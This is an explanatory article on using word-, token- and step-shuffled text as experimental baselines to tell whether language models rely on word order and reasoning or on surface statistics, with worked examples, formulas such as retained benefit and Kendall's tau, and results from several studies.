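# Scrambled and shuffled inputs as baselines for separating meaning from surface statistics

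## What a scrambled baseline is

A scrambled baseline is a test condition in which researchers damage a text in a known way, give it to a language model, and compare the model's score with its score on the undamaged text. The simplest way to damage a text is to shuffle its words. "The dog bit the postman" and "the postman bit the dog" report different events but have the same bag of words (the words of a text with their counts, without their order), so after a shuffle, no reader can say for certain which sentence it was. By contrast, the film review "a tedious, clumsy, joyless waste of two hours" is still plainly negative when shuffled into "hours joyless two of clumsy waste a tedious", even though the result is hardly English.

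The shuffle removed the word order from both texts and kept the words. How much information this loses depends on the text, the question and the language. Shuffling can hide who needs a bandage without hiding whether an animal appears. It can also obscure a film review's verdict, since "the acting is good, not bad" and "the acting is bad, not good" contain the same words. *Word Order Does Matter (And Shuffled Language Models Know It)* (Abdou, Ravishankar and colleagues, 2022) points out that word order in Finnish and Turkish mainly conveys the topic or emphasis. Case endings in those languages carry much of the information about who acts on whom, so a shuffle removes less information about the event than it does in English.

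If scrambling the input hardly changes a score, the information that scrambling destroyed was not needed to get that score. Most of the difficulty in interpreting the result is that this conclusion applies only to the particular score measured.

### The models and the texts they read

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, define a language model as a system that predicts the next word from the previous words by giving each possible next word a probability. More precisely, it predicts tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In pretraining, developers adjust the model's weights, the numbers inside it, so that it gets better at predicting the next token across a very large body of text. Fine-tuning continues training on a smaller collection with a particular purpose. It may pair instructions with good responses or, as Jurafsky and Martin describe for an older family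 of models, pair sentences with labels such as "positive" and "negative" to turn the model into a classifier.

A prompt is the text a user gives a trained model. It doesn't change the model's weights, and it may include demonstrations, which are worked examples of the task. A chain of thought, or reasoning trace, is the text a model writes before its final answer. "Rationale" is a broader term for any written justification of an answer, whether by a person or a model.

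Researchers can scramble the text at any of these points, and the choice affects what a result means. Shuffled sentences are unfamiliar to a model trained only on ordinary prose, but a model pretrained on shuffled prose may have adapted to them.

When scrambling the input barely lowers a model's performance, researchers usually suspect that the model relies on surface statistics. These are regularities in which words occur, how often, and near which others, and a model can use them without working out what a sentence says. For example, a classifier can learn that "joyless" turns up in bad reviews and apply that fact without using grammar. Futrell and Mahowald (2026), in *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, argue that today's language models also represent hierarchical structure, the nesting of phrases within phrases, and cite studies that intervene on models' internal states as evidence.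 They use the term "String Statistics Strawman" for the view that a language model can have nothing except surface statistics because it learns from strings of words. They compare this view to the claim that people can only represent patterns of sound because they learn language from sound.

If they are right, a scrambled baseline cannot show that a model doesn't represent grammar. A model may represent grammar and still pass a particular test using word counts alone, because the test doesn't require grammar. The method measures what information the model needed to get its score, which depends on both the model and the test.

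### Four things that go by the name of meaning

Claims that a model "does not need meaning" conflate several properties of a text, which different kinds of damage destroy. A small problem can illustrate the differences: A shop has 3 boxes of 12 eggs, and 5 eggs break. How many are left? A correct trace is "3 × 12 = 36. 36 − 5 = 31."

A word shuffle preserves what individual words mean, for example, that eggs come in boxes and break. To disrupt those meanings, an experimenter has to scramble the letters within words or replace the words with other material.

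Jurafsky and Martin (2015), in an earlier draft of the same textbook, describe understanding an event as being able to answer who did what to whom. In English, this is the main information that shuffling words destroys, as in the postman example. Shuffling whole sentences preserves it, because each sentence stays intact.

Whether a step follows from the steps before it is a separate question. In *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces*, a survey of evaluation criteria, Lee and Hockenmaier (2025) distinguish validity, meaning that a step contains no error, from coherence, meaning that earlier steps have supplied what it needs. If "36 − 5 = 31" comes first in the egg trace, the subtraction is correct, but the trace is incoherent because no earlier step produces the 36. Lee and Hockenmaier name random shuffling as an intuitive way to create this kind of failure. If the steps stay in order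 but one reads "3 × 12 = 35", that step is invalid.

Finally, a text can be relevant or irrelevant to the problem at hand. A swapped trace is well formed but belongs to a different problem. If the egg question comes with a correct calculation of a train's speed, the words are meaningful, the sentences are intact and each step follows, but none of it is about eggs. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) corrupted training data by swapping traces between problems.

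| Damage | Word meanings | Who did what to whom | Steps follow | About the problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle all the words | Kept | Lost, unless grammar or common sense supplies it | Lost | Topic kept |
| Shuffle whole steps | Kept | Kept | Coherence lost, single steps still correct | Kept |
| Put an error into a step | Kept | Mostly kept | Broken at that step | Mostly kept |
| Swap in another problem's trace | Kept | Kept | Kept within the trace | Lost |
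| Replace all letters at random | Lost | Lost | Lost | Lost |

Each row provides evidence about something different. For example, if a model does as well with shuffled steps as with ordered ones, that doesn't show whether it uses the grammar of sentences, because shuffling the steps leaves that grammar intact. There are also intermediate cases, such as the block shuffle, which cuts a text into runs of n words, keeps the order within each run and randomises the order of the runs.

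### The basic comparison

The test needs an intact condition, a scrambled condition and a floor condition, in which the experimenter removes the text or replaces it with material that carries no relevant information. *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?* (Wang and Wei, 2026) uses all three. One model writes a rationale for a question. The experimenters then ask an answering model (in some set-ups the same model) for the final answer, with the full rationale, a shuffled copy or no rationale in its context. Because the rationale is fixed before the experimenters shuffle or remove it, any difference in accuracy comes from the text and not from how the model wrote it.

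The same drop from intact to shuffled input can support nearly opposite conclusions, depending on the floor. Suppose a model scores 80 per cent with the intact rationale and 75 with the shuffled one, a drop of five points. If it scores 50 with no rationale, the intact rationale adds 30 points and the shuffled one adds 25, so order contributed little. If it scores 74 with no rationale, the intact rationale adds 6 points and the shuffled one adds only 1, so most of the gain depended on order.

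A floor is seldom zero, because a model can guess on a multiple-choice test or may already know the answer. Studies also build floors in different ways. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* (2026) compares shuffled reasoning with both no reasoning and a string of random tokens. *Unnatural Error Correction* (Cao, Kojima and colleagues, 2023) scrambles the letters inside words, and its floor replaces the real letters with random ones. These choices can give different scores, because removing a text also removes its length and layout, while random material keeps the length but may itself disrupt the model's output.

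### Three explanations of a small loss

Suppose the comparison is sound and the scrambled score comes out close to the intact one. At least three different things could have happened.

One is order insensitivity, meaning that the model ignores word order. It would treat the two sentences about the dog and the postman alike, so it would get one of them wrong whenever the answer depended on who bit whom.

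Another explanation is redundancy, where word order adds nothing that the words do not already give. Chen, O'Donnell and Reddy (2024) argue for this explanation in *When does word order matter and when doesn't it?* Their example "The cat is chasing two balls" can still be understood when scrambled into "Is chasing two balls the cat", because the singular verb agrees only with the cat and balls do not chase things. "Sam throws the rock" is recoverable for a similar reason, but "Sam beats John" is not, since John could as easily have beaten Sam.

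Chen and colleagues turn the idea into a quantity. Let s be the original sentence and t a shuffled version of it. Their measure is the pointwise mutual information,

pmi(s; t) = log₂ [ p(s | t) / p(s) ],

which gives, in bits, how much the shuffled words reveal about the original sentence. The sentence itself carries −log₂ p(s) bits, so the shuffle has cost the difference between the two, which is −log₂ p(s | t). Say that only the two dog-and-postman sentences are candidates. If they are equally likely, p(s | t) is ½ and the shuffle costs one bit. But dogs bite postmen more often than the reverse. If the odds are nineteen to one, the shuffle costs about 0.07 bits when the dog did the biting and about 4.3 bits when the postman did. A test built from expected events can therefore show a small loss even though word order fixes the meaning of every sentence in it.

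The measure misses some kinds of redundancy. Nobody could reconstruct the exact order of the shuffled film review, but readers don't need it to identify the verdict. Redundancy here depends on the question as well as the text, so the order would not be redundant if the question were which fault the critic mentioned first.

The remaining explanation is repair, in which the model works out the original order and then uses it. Such a model can do well on scrambled text even though it relies on word order. To test for both steps, Cao and colleagues asked models to reconstruct scrambled sentences and, separately, to answer questions from scrambled passages. They included the second task because a model might fail at the first only because the instruction is unusual. Success at restoring a text on request shows that a model can repair it, but not that it did so while answering a question.

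Models can repair scrambled input without writing out a corrected version. *Word Form Matters* (2025) describes models recovering the meaning of letter-scrambled words progressively, from one internal layer to the next. According to *How Order-Sensitive Are LLMs?* (2026), however, models restore scrambled expressions only part of the time, and more often when neighbouring parts have stayed together.

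Repair and redundancy are easy to confuse because repair depends on redundancy. A model can only restore an order that the surviving words indicate. Redundancy is a property of the text and the question, while repair is something the model does. Even when a sentence is fully recoverable, the model may have answered from a keyword instead. The three-way comparison cannot distinguish among the explanations by itself, so further tests are needed, such as pairs of sentences with the same words but different correct answers.

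### Correct answers, valid traces and faithful reasoning

When the scrambled text is a chain of thought, correctness, validity and faithfulness are distinct. An answer is correct if it matches the right answer. A trace is valid if every step is correct for the problem it accompanies, so a trace swapped in from another problem is invalid even if its arithmetic is right. Stated reasoning is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer.

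A correct answer, a valid trace and a faithful trace can each occur without the others. "3 × 12 = 35. 35 − 4 = 31" reaches the right number of eggs by two errors that cancel. A model that had memorised the egg problem might produce 31 from memory and write out the correct multiplication and subtraction, though neither step played a part in producing the answer. Its trace would be valid but unfaithful. If a model multiplied wrongly and based its answer on that mistake, a trace showing the mistake would be invalid but faithful. In *Measuring AI Reasoning*, Nwadike, Iklassov and colleagues (2026) argue on similar grounds that accuracy alone is a poor measure of reasoning, because recall and simple association can also yield correct answers. They want evaluators to treat the validity and faithfulness of traces as targets in their own right.

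Validity is the easier of the two to check, at least in formal domains. Valmeekam and colleagues work with mazes, where the trace is a log of a standard search algorithm's operations, so a program can check each operation against the algorithm's rules. Ordinary prose has no such rules, so a judge of a written argument has to interpret what each sentence was meant to do.

Faithfulness is harder to judge because the text alone doesn't show it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate it from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to people. They conclude that a test of faithfulness should not use human judgements of an explanation's quality. Nor should it use correct-answer labels, because a faithful explanation should account for a model's mistakes just as well as its successes. They also consider strict faithfulness nearly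 unattainable and call for a graded measure. Lee and Hockenmaier report that the word more commonly means a text's consistency with its source or with its own earlier steps. That meaning is closer to groundedness and validity, and a paper that reports "unfaithful" reasoning may be using either sense.

Faithfulness also concerns a particular model and the answer it gave. In Wang and Wei's design, the answering model is often not the one that wrote the rationale. The answering model's accuracy on a shuffled copy shows which features of the text help a reader. Wang and Wei treat this as a separate question from whether the rationale was faithful to the computation of the model that wrote it.

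## Choosing what to scramble and what to keep

A scramble is most informative when it removes one property of a text and preserves the others, but few scrambles do only that. Shuffling the words of a solution breaks up its steps as well as their order, so an experimenter testing whether step order matters has to move whole steps. An experimenter studying grammar can shuffle the words within each sentence and keep the sentences in order.

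### The operations

The table shows eleven operations applied to one solution of the egg problem: "Three boxes hold 12 eggs each. That makes 36 eggs. Then 5 eggs break. So 31 eggs remain." Punctuation stays attached to the word before it, as in Wang and Wei, who form blocks by splitting a text at its spaces.

| Operation | The egg text afterwards | Destroys | Preserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shuffle letters within words | Terhe bxeso hlod 12 gesg hcae. … | Spelling | Word order, word lengths, digits |
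| Shuffle tokens (here "boxes" is box + es, "remain" is rem + ain) | ain eggs box 36 rem So es … | Word order and longer words | Token counts |
| Shuffle words | 36 eggs Then each. 31 boxes eggs. remain. 5 So Three eggs That break. 12 hold eggs makes | Grammar and the order of steps | The bag of words |
| Shuffle words within each sentence | eggs Three each. 12 hold boxes eggs. makes 36 That 5 break. Then eggs remain. So eggs 31 | Grammar | Which words share a sentence, order of sentences |
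| Shuffle three-word blocks | eggs break. So That makes 36 31 eggs remain. Three boxes hold eggs. Then 5 12 eggs each. | Order beyond three words | Short phrases |
| Shuffle sentences | So 31 eggs remain. That makes 36 eggs. Three boxes hold 12 eggs each. Then 5 eggs break. | Order of steps | Every sentence |
| Draw words at random by frequency | eggs So 12 break. eggs each. 12 That eggs. 36 makes eggs So Then 5 eggs 12 hold | All order, and some of the rarer words | Rough word frequencies |
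| Change the numbers | Three boxes hold 15 eggs each. That makes 52 eggs. Then 8 eggs break. So 19 eggs remain. | The arithmetic and the answer | Wording and layout |
| Mask digits | Three boxes hold ■■ eggs each. That makes ■■ eggs. … | Most quantities | Wording, length |
| Mask letters | ■■■■■ ■■■■■ ■■■■ 12 ■■■■ ■■■■. … | Vocabulary | Digits, punctuation, length |
| Swap in another item's text | A train covers 120 km in 2 hours. So it does 60 km an hour. | Relevance | Sense and logic within the text |

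Accuracy often drops most when the shuffled unit changes from words to tokens. In *The Readout Shortcut* (2026), Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, answered school mathematics problems from scrambled copies of its own correct solutions. It kept 82.1 per cent of its accuracy with shuffled steps, 77.0 per cent with shuffled words and 14.6 per cent with shuffled tokens. *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* reports a similar drop for three much larger models on competition mathematics, from 62 to 90 per cent accuracy after a word shuffle to 1 to 16 per cent after a token shuffle. A claim that a model tolerates "shuffled reasoning" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which unit was shuffled.

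Token shuffles also disrupt text more in some languages than in others. In *Vocabulary Shapes Cross-Lingual Variation of Word-Order Learnability in Language Models*, Mayer Martins, Jumelet and colleagues (2026) give the example of the Czech verb "maluje" (paints), which a tokeniser might split into "ma" and "luje". Shuffling these tokens breaks up the verb as well as the sentence. Across ten European languages, token shuffles made text harder for their models to predict than word shuffles did. The difference was largest in the Baltic, Slavic and Uralic languages, which tend to use more tokens per word. Word shuffles avoid this problem, but they keep the tokens within each word in order, which matters when models train on scrambled text.

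Even a thorough shuffle can leave traces of the original order. In the word-shuffled egg text, four capital letters still show which words began a sentence, and four full stops show which ended one. Mayer Martins and colleagues put every word in lower case and removed punctuation for this reason. When sentences are shuffled, words such as "then" and "so" give clues to their order, and step numbers reveal it completely. Numbering can also exaggerate the effect of losing the order. A Qwen model in *The Readout Shortcut* wrote its solutions as numbered lists, and when it was given the steps back out of order, 79.6 per cent of its errors were continuations of the list instead of answers. Those errors reflect the disrupted format and are little evidence of whether the model needed the steps in order.

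Sampling words by frequency resembles shuffling but can omit some words entirely. In an 18-word text, a word that occurs once has a (17/18)¹⁸ chance, about 36 per cent, of never appearing in the sample. The sample in the table is missing "31", the answer. In a long text the two methods should give similar results, since a word that occurs thirty times will appear about thirty times in the sample. One result in *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* is therefore puzzling, because the same models that scored 62 to 90 per cent on shuffled words scored 0 to 3 per cent on sampled ones. The paper describes the samples as following the word frequencies of the reasoning chain. If each long chain supplied its own frequencies, a repeated answer would nearly always appear in the sample. Frequencies pooled over many chains would explain the gap better, because few of the sampled words would then come from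 the problem being solved.

Changing the numbers can make the arithmetic false, as in the table's version, or keep it valid. Changing 12, 36 and 31 to 15, 45 and 40 gives a valid solution to a different egg problem, so the result is a swapped trace with the original wording. Masking digits leaves the word "Three" in place. Deleting letters, unlike masking them, shortens the egg text to little more than "12. 36. 5. 31."

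Randomly shuffling texts between items leaves, on average, one item with its own text, however many items there are. Giving each item the next one's text avoids this. On a four-option test, about a quarter of the swapped texts will still support the correct letter by chance. Swapping texts within a subject keeps the topic, while swapping across subjects removes it. As a follow-up test of claims about understanding, an experimenter can replace the content words with invented ones, which removes the topic but keeps the grammar.

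### How much a random shuffle changes

A random shuffle sometimes leaves a text unchanged. Three words have 3 × 2 × 1 = 6 possible orders, so a three-word text stays the same one time in six. If an experimenter keeps the unchanged copies in the scrambled condition, the measured drop in performance is only five sixths of the drop among texts that changed. Shuffling the steps of a four-step solution leaves it intact one time in 24.

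Most weak shuffles change something but leave phrases standing. Take a text of n different words, which has n − 1 neighbouring pairs. To find the chance that a given pair survives, glue its two words together. The glued text has (n − 1)! orders, out of n! for the separate words, so the pair survives with probability 1/n. Adding up over all the pairs gives an average of

(n − 1) × 1/n = (n − 1)/n

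surviving pairs. This is always slightly less than one pair, however long the text is. In a three-word text it amounts to a third of the pairs, and in a hundred-word text to one per cent.

Shuffling larger units preserves far more neighbouring pairs. The egg text has 17. Cutting it into six three-word blocks protects the 12 pairs inside the blocks, and on average another 5/6 of a pair survives because blocks happen to land in their original order, so about three quarters of the pairs remain. Shuffling the four sentences preserves about 87 per cent. This matters when scores recover quickly as blocks get longer, because even short blocks restore most of the immediate context.

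Kendall's tau measures how far a new order departs from the original. Take every pair of items, neighbours or not. A pair is concordant if its two items are still in their original relative order, and discordant if they have changed places. With C concordant and D discordant pairs among n items,

τ = (C − D) / [n(n − 1)/2].

The original order scores 1, a complete reversal scores −1, and random orders average 0. The sentence shuffle in the table puts the original sentences in the order 4, 2, 1, 3. Two of the six sentence pairs keep their original order and four are reversed, so τ = (2 − 4)/6, or about −0.33.

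*CRoS* (2026), a training method that uses scrambled chains of thought, rejects weak shuffles by drawing random orders until one has τ of at most 0.3. If 200 draws all fail, it keeps the one with the lowest τ. It leaves out chains with fewer than four steps. For a chain of four steps, the threshold requires at least three discordant pairs, which rules out 9 of the 24 orders, including the original and the three that only swap two neighbouring steps.

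The threshold matters much less for long texts. A random order of n items has n(n − 1)/4 discordant pairs on average, with a variance of n(n − 1)(2n + 5)/72 (*Compression in the Space of Permutations*, 2014). The standard deviation of tau is therefore about 0.49 for four items, 0.16 for twenty and 0.07 for a hundred. A cut-off of 0.3 rejects more than a third of the draws for four items, about 3 per cent for twenty and practically none for a hundred.

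A low τ doesn't guarantee a thorough scramble. Swapping the two halves of the egg text gives a τ of −0.06, close to the average for a random order, yet 16 of the 17 neighbouring pairs survive. A full reversal has a τ of −1, so it also passes any upper threshold. Mayer Martins and colleagues found that models trained on reversed sentences could predict them almost as well as models trained on normal sentences could predict those, so a reversal keeps most of the regularity in a language. An experimenter who wants disorder should therefore also reject strongly negative values of τ and count the neighbouring pairs that survive.

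For some purposes, a range of disorder is more useful than a single strong shuffle. Mayer Martins and colleagues draw word orders from the Mallows model, which gives each order a probability proportional to e^(−θd), where d is the number of word pairs whose original order is reversed and θ is a parameter the experimenter sets. At θ = 0, every order is equally likely. At θ = 1, each extra reversed pair makes an order about 2.7 times less likely, which produces light local shuffles such as "robot the paints cat the" for "the robot paints the cat". Large negative values of θ produce reversals of the whole sentence.

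They draw only one random order for each sentence length and apply it to every sentence of that length. A fresh order for each sentence would add randomness that no model could learn to predict, and this would account for part of any rise in prediction error. A fixed rule adds almost none, which suits their purpose of training models from scratch on each scrambled language. Fresh draws are safer for testing a model that is already trained, because under a fixed rule, an order that happens to change little would affect every test sentence of that length.

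### When reordering is not damage

The derivation "a = 3; b = 4; c = a + b; d = 2c" has 24 possible orders, of which two are valid: the original and the one that swaps the first two lines. Those lines don't depend on each other, so swapping them introduces no error that could mislead a model. Each of the other 22 orders uses at least one value before it is defined.

Tau does not reflect this difference because it weights all pairs equally. The orders c, a, b, d and b, a, d, c both have two discordant pairs and a tau of 0.33. The first breaks two dependencies, because c needs both a and b, while the second breaks one. For reasoning traces, counting broken dependencies measures damage better than counting displaced steps.

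*Order Doesn't Matter, But Reasoning Does* (He, He and colleagues, 2025) identifies such dependencies in three sets of logic problems. GPT-4o-mini, given the correct label, wrote a step-by-step solution and then listed the premises and earlier steps that each step used. These links form a directed acyclic graph, a set of one-way links with no loops. An order is valid if each step comes after everything it depends on. The paper defines the Topological Freedom Index as the number of valid orders divided by n!, the number of possible orders of n steps. The derivation above scores 2/24, or about 0.08, while four independent steps would score 1.

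The three sets differ greatly on this index. In FOLIO, a collection of inference problems in natural language, 49.9 per cent of the solutions scored between 0 and 0.1. In RuleTaker, 44.0 per cent scored between 0.9 and 1, as did 27.0 per cent in LogicNLI. The same step shuffle would thus invalidate many FOLIO solutions but leave nearly half the RuleTaker solutions as valid as before, so a small drop in performance on RuleTaker would provide almost no evidence about whether a model follows an argument. However, the index depends on the quality of the solutions. He and colleagues suspect that some of the loosely connected solutions were poor, and a solution with a single step scores 1 automatically.

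In one study, researchers tried to improve training by fine-tuning three models from 2023 and 2024 on solutions plus copies with the steps in another valid order. Adding the copies raised average accuracy by 1.4 to 4.6 percentage points, depending on the model and on whether the test premises were in their original order. Training on copies that ignored the dependencies between steps gave worse results where those dependencies were tight. On FOLIO with shuffled premises, Llama 3 8B scored 76.9 per cent with valid reorderings and 69.2 with random ones, while Llama 2 13B scored 73.9 and 69.2. These drops fit the idea that only invalid orders do harm, but Mistral 7B stayed level at about 72 per cent on FOLIO, where the effect should have been clearest. Changes on the other two datasets were mostly smaller.

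Reordering the premises of a logic problem usually doesn't change what follows from them, so a model that does worse when independent premises move is inconsistent. That inconsistency is worth testing for, but the test differs from a scrambled baseline, which removes information from the text.

Case endings can also allow a sentence to be reordered. Mayer Martins and colleagues give the Czech example "Robot maluje kočku" (the robot paints the cat), which is grammatical and keeps its core meaning in all six orders. But they found that languages with freer word order, such as Czech and Finnish, were as a group no easier for models to learn in shuffled form than languages such as English and French. Vocabulary statistics predicted the differences between languages better than freedom of word order did. It would therefore be risky to generalise from one example to a whole language, and the actual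 material needs checking even when the language is labelled "free word order".

### Checking that order carries information

If a reader could reconstruct the original from the shuffled words, a small drop in performance is ambiguous. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* (Whitammer, Lanka and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to look for such material before testing. The procedure takes a bag of words and searches for the order to which a language model, GPT-2, assigns the highest probability. It starts from a random order, cuts the sentence at three to five places, rearranges the pieces and scores the candidates with GPT-2. If the best candidate is more probable than the current order, the search continues from there. It stops after 128 rounds without an improvement. If the result matches the original or means the same, the words alone were enough to determine the message.

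Recovery of the original word order was good for short stretches. In a separate experiment, GPT-2 scored every possible order of the last seven words before a given point, with the earlier text left intact. The true order was the most probable of the 5,040 in 83 per cent of cases. The passages came from a re-creation of GPT-2's training data, so the figure may be higher than it would be on unfamiliar text. For whole sentences without punctuation, Whitammer and colleagues measured recovery with BLEU, a score out of 100 for runs of words shared with the original. Between sentences of 5 to 9 words and those of 40 to 49, the score fell from 77.4 to 31.4 on Wikipedia and from 75.0 to 23.1 on abstracts of scientific papers.

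A plausible reconstruction can also change the meaning of the original. One Wikipedia sentence said that an essay by Mao Zedong had furthered a thesis of Marx and Lenin. The search returned a fluent sentence in which Marx and Lenin wrote the essay and Mao had the thesis. Such a swap barely changes overlap scores, so someone has to read a sample of the reconstructions and check whether the answer to the test question would change.

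Whitammer and colleagues also applied the search to GLUE, a set of language tests, using BERT, a 2018 model they had fine-tuned on ordinary text. The table shows its scores on three of the tests. The grammaticality score is a correlation multiplied by 100, and the others are percentages correct.

| Test | Original order | Random order | Order inferred from the words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) | 83.7 | 65.5 | 79.4 |
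| Sentiment of film reviews (SST-2) | 91.9 | 80.7 | 86.0 |
| Whether a sentence is grammatical (CoLA) | 58.2 | 0.4 | 39.2 |

The last column shows that most of the information carried by word order in the first test was redundant, although the middle column alone would suggest that order carries a lot of information in all three tests. BERT needed its input in a sensible order, but another model could reconstruct that order from the bag of words. Larger versions of GPT-2 reconstructed newspaper sentences better than the small one, so a search with a current model would probably find more redundancy than these figures show.

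A different measure comes from information theory. Montemurro and Zanette (2011), in *Universal Entropy of Word Ordering Across Linguistic Families*, estimated the entropy of 7,077 texts in eight languages, meaning the average uncertainty about the next word, in bits. For the original texts they used a method based on data compression, in which repeated patterns lower the estimate. For the shuffled texts they could calculate it directly by counting arrangements. If a text has N words and its different words occur n₁, n₂, …, n_K times, the entropy per word after shuffling is

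H_s = (1/N) log₂ [N! / (n₁! n₂! … n_K!)].

The words of "The dog bit the postman" have 5!/2! = 60 distinguishable orders, because exchanging the two copies of "the" changes nothing. Shuffled English texts had an average entropy, H_s, of 9.1 bits per word, 3.4 more than the 5.7 of the originals. Finnish had higher entropies, 10.4 shuffled and 7.1 original, but nearly the same difference, and the average difference across all eight languages was about 3.3 bits. Texts generated by drawing words at their original frequencies gave a similar difference of about 3.6 bits. Montemurro and Zanette proved that the two kinds of random text have the same entropy as their length approaches infinity.

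A difference of 3.3 bits means that order makes the next word about ten times easier to predict. This is compatible with Whitammer and colleagues' conclusion that order adds little to the words, because strong rules of order make a shuffled text look very unlike real language but also leave few plausible ways of putting the same words back together. The entropy difference measures how much regularity a shuffle destroys, and much of that regularity may be recoverable. It also comes from shuffling entire texts, many of them books, so it includes the tendency of words to cluster by subject as well as the effects of grammar. The reconstruction check is a more direct way to choose test items.

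Mohammadi, Frank and colleagues (2026), in *Language Re-generation*, trained models to restore scrambled sentences to their original order. Grammatically related words tend to stand close together, a property called information locality, and the researchers expected order to be harder to recover the more a scramble separated such words. They started with versions of GPT-2 trained only on scrambled English, so that knowledge of ordinary English could not help, and fine-tuned each on 100,000 pairs of scrambled and original sentences. One scramble shuffled tokens within windows of three, another reversed everything after a random point, and the last shuffled the whole sentence.

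Besides checking for exact matches, they scored the output from 0 to 1 on how many grammatical links it shared with the original, such as "dog" being the subject of "bit".

| Scramble | Exact matches, speech (about 12 words) | Links, speech | Exact matches, books (about 47 words) | Links, books |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reversed after a random point | 29% | 0.67 | 52% | 0.84 |
| Shuffled within windows of three | 17% | 0.53 | 25% | 0.77 |
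| Shuffled throughout | 23% | 0.51 | 1% | 0.14 |

Recovery improved with sentence length when the scramble kept words near their original neighbours, but became almost impossible for longer sentences when it did not. When the models failed to restore fully shuffled book sentences, they linked the wrong words, but the average distance between linked words was 3.20 places, close to the roughly 3.16 in the originals.

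Sentence length therefore affects what a scrambled baseline can show. When questions are a dozen words long, a model may show only a small loss even after a full shuffle because it has repaired the word order. That explanation is less likely for sentences four times as long, though how much less depends on the model. These were small models deliberately deprived of ordinary English, whereas a current model has been trained on a great deal of it. Asking the current model to restore a sample of the scrambled items gives a better estimate of how much of their order it could have recovered.

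## Choosing the comparison conditions and the score

A model that scores 65 per cent on scrambled text may have kept most of the benefit it got from intact text, or very little. The answer depends on the floor (the score it could get without any useful input), the kind of score, and how much of the difference between the intact and scrambled scores is due to chance.

### Retained benefit

Let I be the intact score, S the scrambled score and F the floor. The intact text raises the score by I − F and the scrambled text raises it by S − F. The retained benefit is the second gain as a share of the first:

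R = (S − F) / (I − F).

Suppose a model scores 80 per cent with the intact text, 65 with the scrambled text and 50 with no text. The intact text adds 30 points and the scrambled text adds 15, so R is 50 per cent. If the questions have four options, an experimenter might instead use the 25 per cent expected from guessing as the floor. The gains become 55 and 40 points, and R rises to 73 per cent. Dividing 65 by 80 sets the floor at zero and gives 81 per cent.

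The same formula can be written as

R = 1 − (I − S) / (I − F).

The drop from intact to scrambled, I − S, is 15 points in all three calculations. A lower floor always makes the loss look smaller because the same drop is divided by a larger benefit.

R exceeds 1 if scrambling improves the score and falls below 0 if the scrambled text scores below the floor. It is also unstable when the intact score is only slightly above the floor. With an intact score of 80 and a floor of 74, raising the scrambled score from 75 to 77 raises R from 17 to 50 per cent. Readers therefore need the three scores as well as R. Some work on reordered chains of thought reports a similar fraction under the name "gap recovery".

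### Choosing the floor

A no-text floor is suitable for testing whether a text helped at all. But the model has to answer in the same way in every condition, because a model that can write out its own reasoning can use it in place of the removed text.

Random words are a suitable baseline for testing whether the original words helped more than any others would have. If the random words confuse the model, they lower the floor and inflate R. This hardly matters on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition whose answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, because *Rethinking Dense Sequential Chains* found that scores with random words were indistinguishable from scores with no reasoning. On a multiple-choice test, the two scores could be much further apart.

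Topic-matched text, such as another passage from the same document, keeps the original's subject and style. This makes it the right lower baseline for testing whether a scrambled text provides anything beyond its topic.

Chance is the score expected from guessing with no knowledge, and language models rarely have no knowledge to use. It works as a floor for newly invented puzzles with balanced answers, where the model can use only the text. For other tasks, chance is more useful as a check, because a score far below chance without the text suggests that the model is failing to answer in the required format.

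Two defensible choices of floor, the baseline score that counts as zero, can give very different results. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello, 2026) measured how much attention each token of a document receives, meaning the weight a model gives it when processing the text, and correlated these profiles between models reading the same document. Within one group of models that share a tokeniser, the correlation was 0.828 on real text, 0.720 on shuffled words and 0.597 on random tokens. With random tokens as the floor, shuffled text keeps 53 per cent of real text's excess agreement. Profiles from two different documents correlated at only about 0.01, though this check used a wider set of models, and with that floor the figure is roughly 87 per cent. The random-token floor is higher because both models still read the same text.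 Subtracting it isolates what language adds to an arbitrary string, whereas subtracting the different-document floor also counts agreement that comes from sharing any text.

The texts in this comparison also differed in length, because the models read at most 2,048 tokens and that limit covered fewer characters of scrambled text than of real text. Maiorca and colleagues consider the ranking of real text above shuffled words secure but treat the size of the gaps below shuffled words as provisional. The 53 per cent figure depends on one of those gaps. An experimenter can avoid the problem by shortening each document before scrambling it, so that every version fits within the limit.

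### When a better score is misleading

*Parameterized Argumentation-based Reasoning Tasks for Benchmarking Generative Language Models* (Steging, Renooij and Verheij, 2025) tests models on puzzles about witnesses. For example, Alice says that the train is late, and Bob says that Alice is lying. The model must believe every witness unless another witness says they are lying, and then say whether to believe that the train is late. In the harder puzzles, several chains of accusations lead back to the first witness. Steging and colleagues expected shuffling the statements to make these puzzles harder, but the accuracy of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, rose from 51.8 to 75.4 per cent.

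The correct answer was "yes" in only 225 of the 2,540 puzzles. The published rates imply the following counts:

| | GPT-4o, original order | GPT-4o, shuffled | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, original order | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" puzzles answered correctly | 213 | 172 | 177 | 79 |
| "No" puzzles answered correctly | 1,101 | 1,739 | 2,028 | 2,200 |
| Accuracy | 51.8% | 75.4% | 86.8% | 89.7% |
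| Matthews correlation | 24.21 | 32.35 | 48.73 | 32.25 |

GPT-4o said "yes" about 1,425 times in the original order and 742 times after the shuffle. It got fewer "yes" puzzles right, but far more "no" puzzles. (The paper's discussion has GPT-4o finding more of the "yes" cases after shuffling. Its table for the original order appears to have the recall and precision columns reversed, since only the reversed values reproduce the published accuracies.)

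The Matthews correlation measures how closely the model's answers follow the correct ones, on a scale where 100 is perfect and uninformative answers score about 0. GPT-4o improved on this measure too, so the shuffle did more than change how often it said "yes". Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more accurate, but its correlation fell by a third because it missed most of the "yes" puzzles, a loss that accuracy alone would not have shown.

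Answering "no" every time would have scored 91 per cent, more than either model scored. Using that as the floor for GPT-4o's accuracy gives an R of 40 per cent, which looks like a substantial loss even though accuracy rose. R is meaningless when the intact score is below the floor. When the correct answers are unbalanced, it is safer to report accuracy separately for each correct answer.

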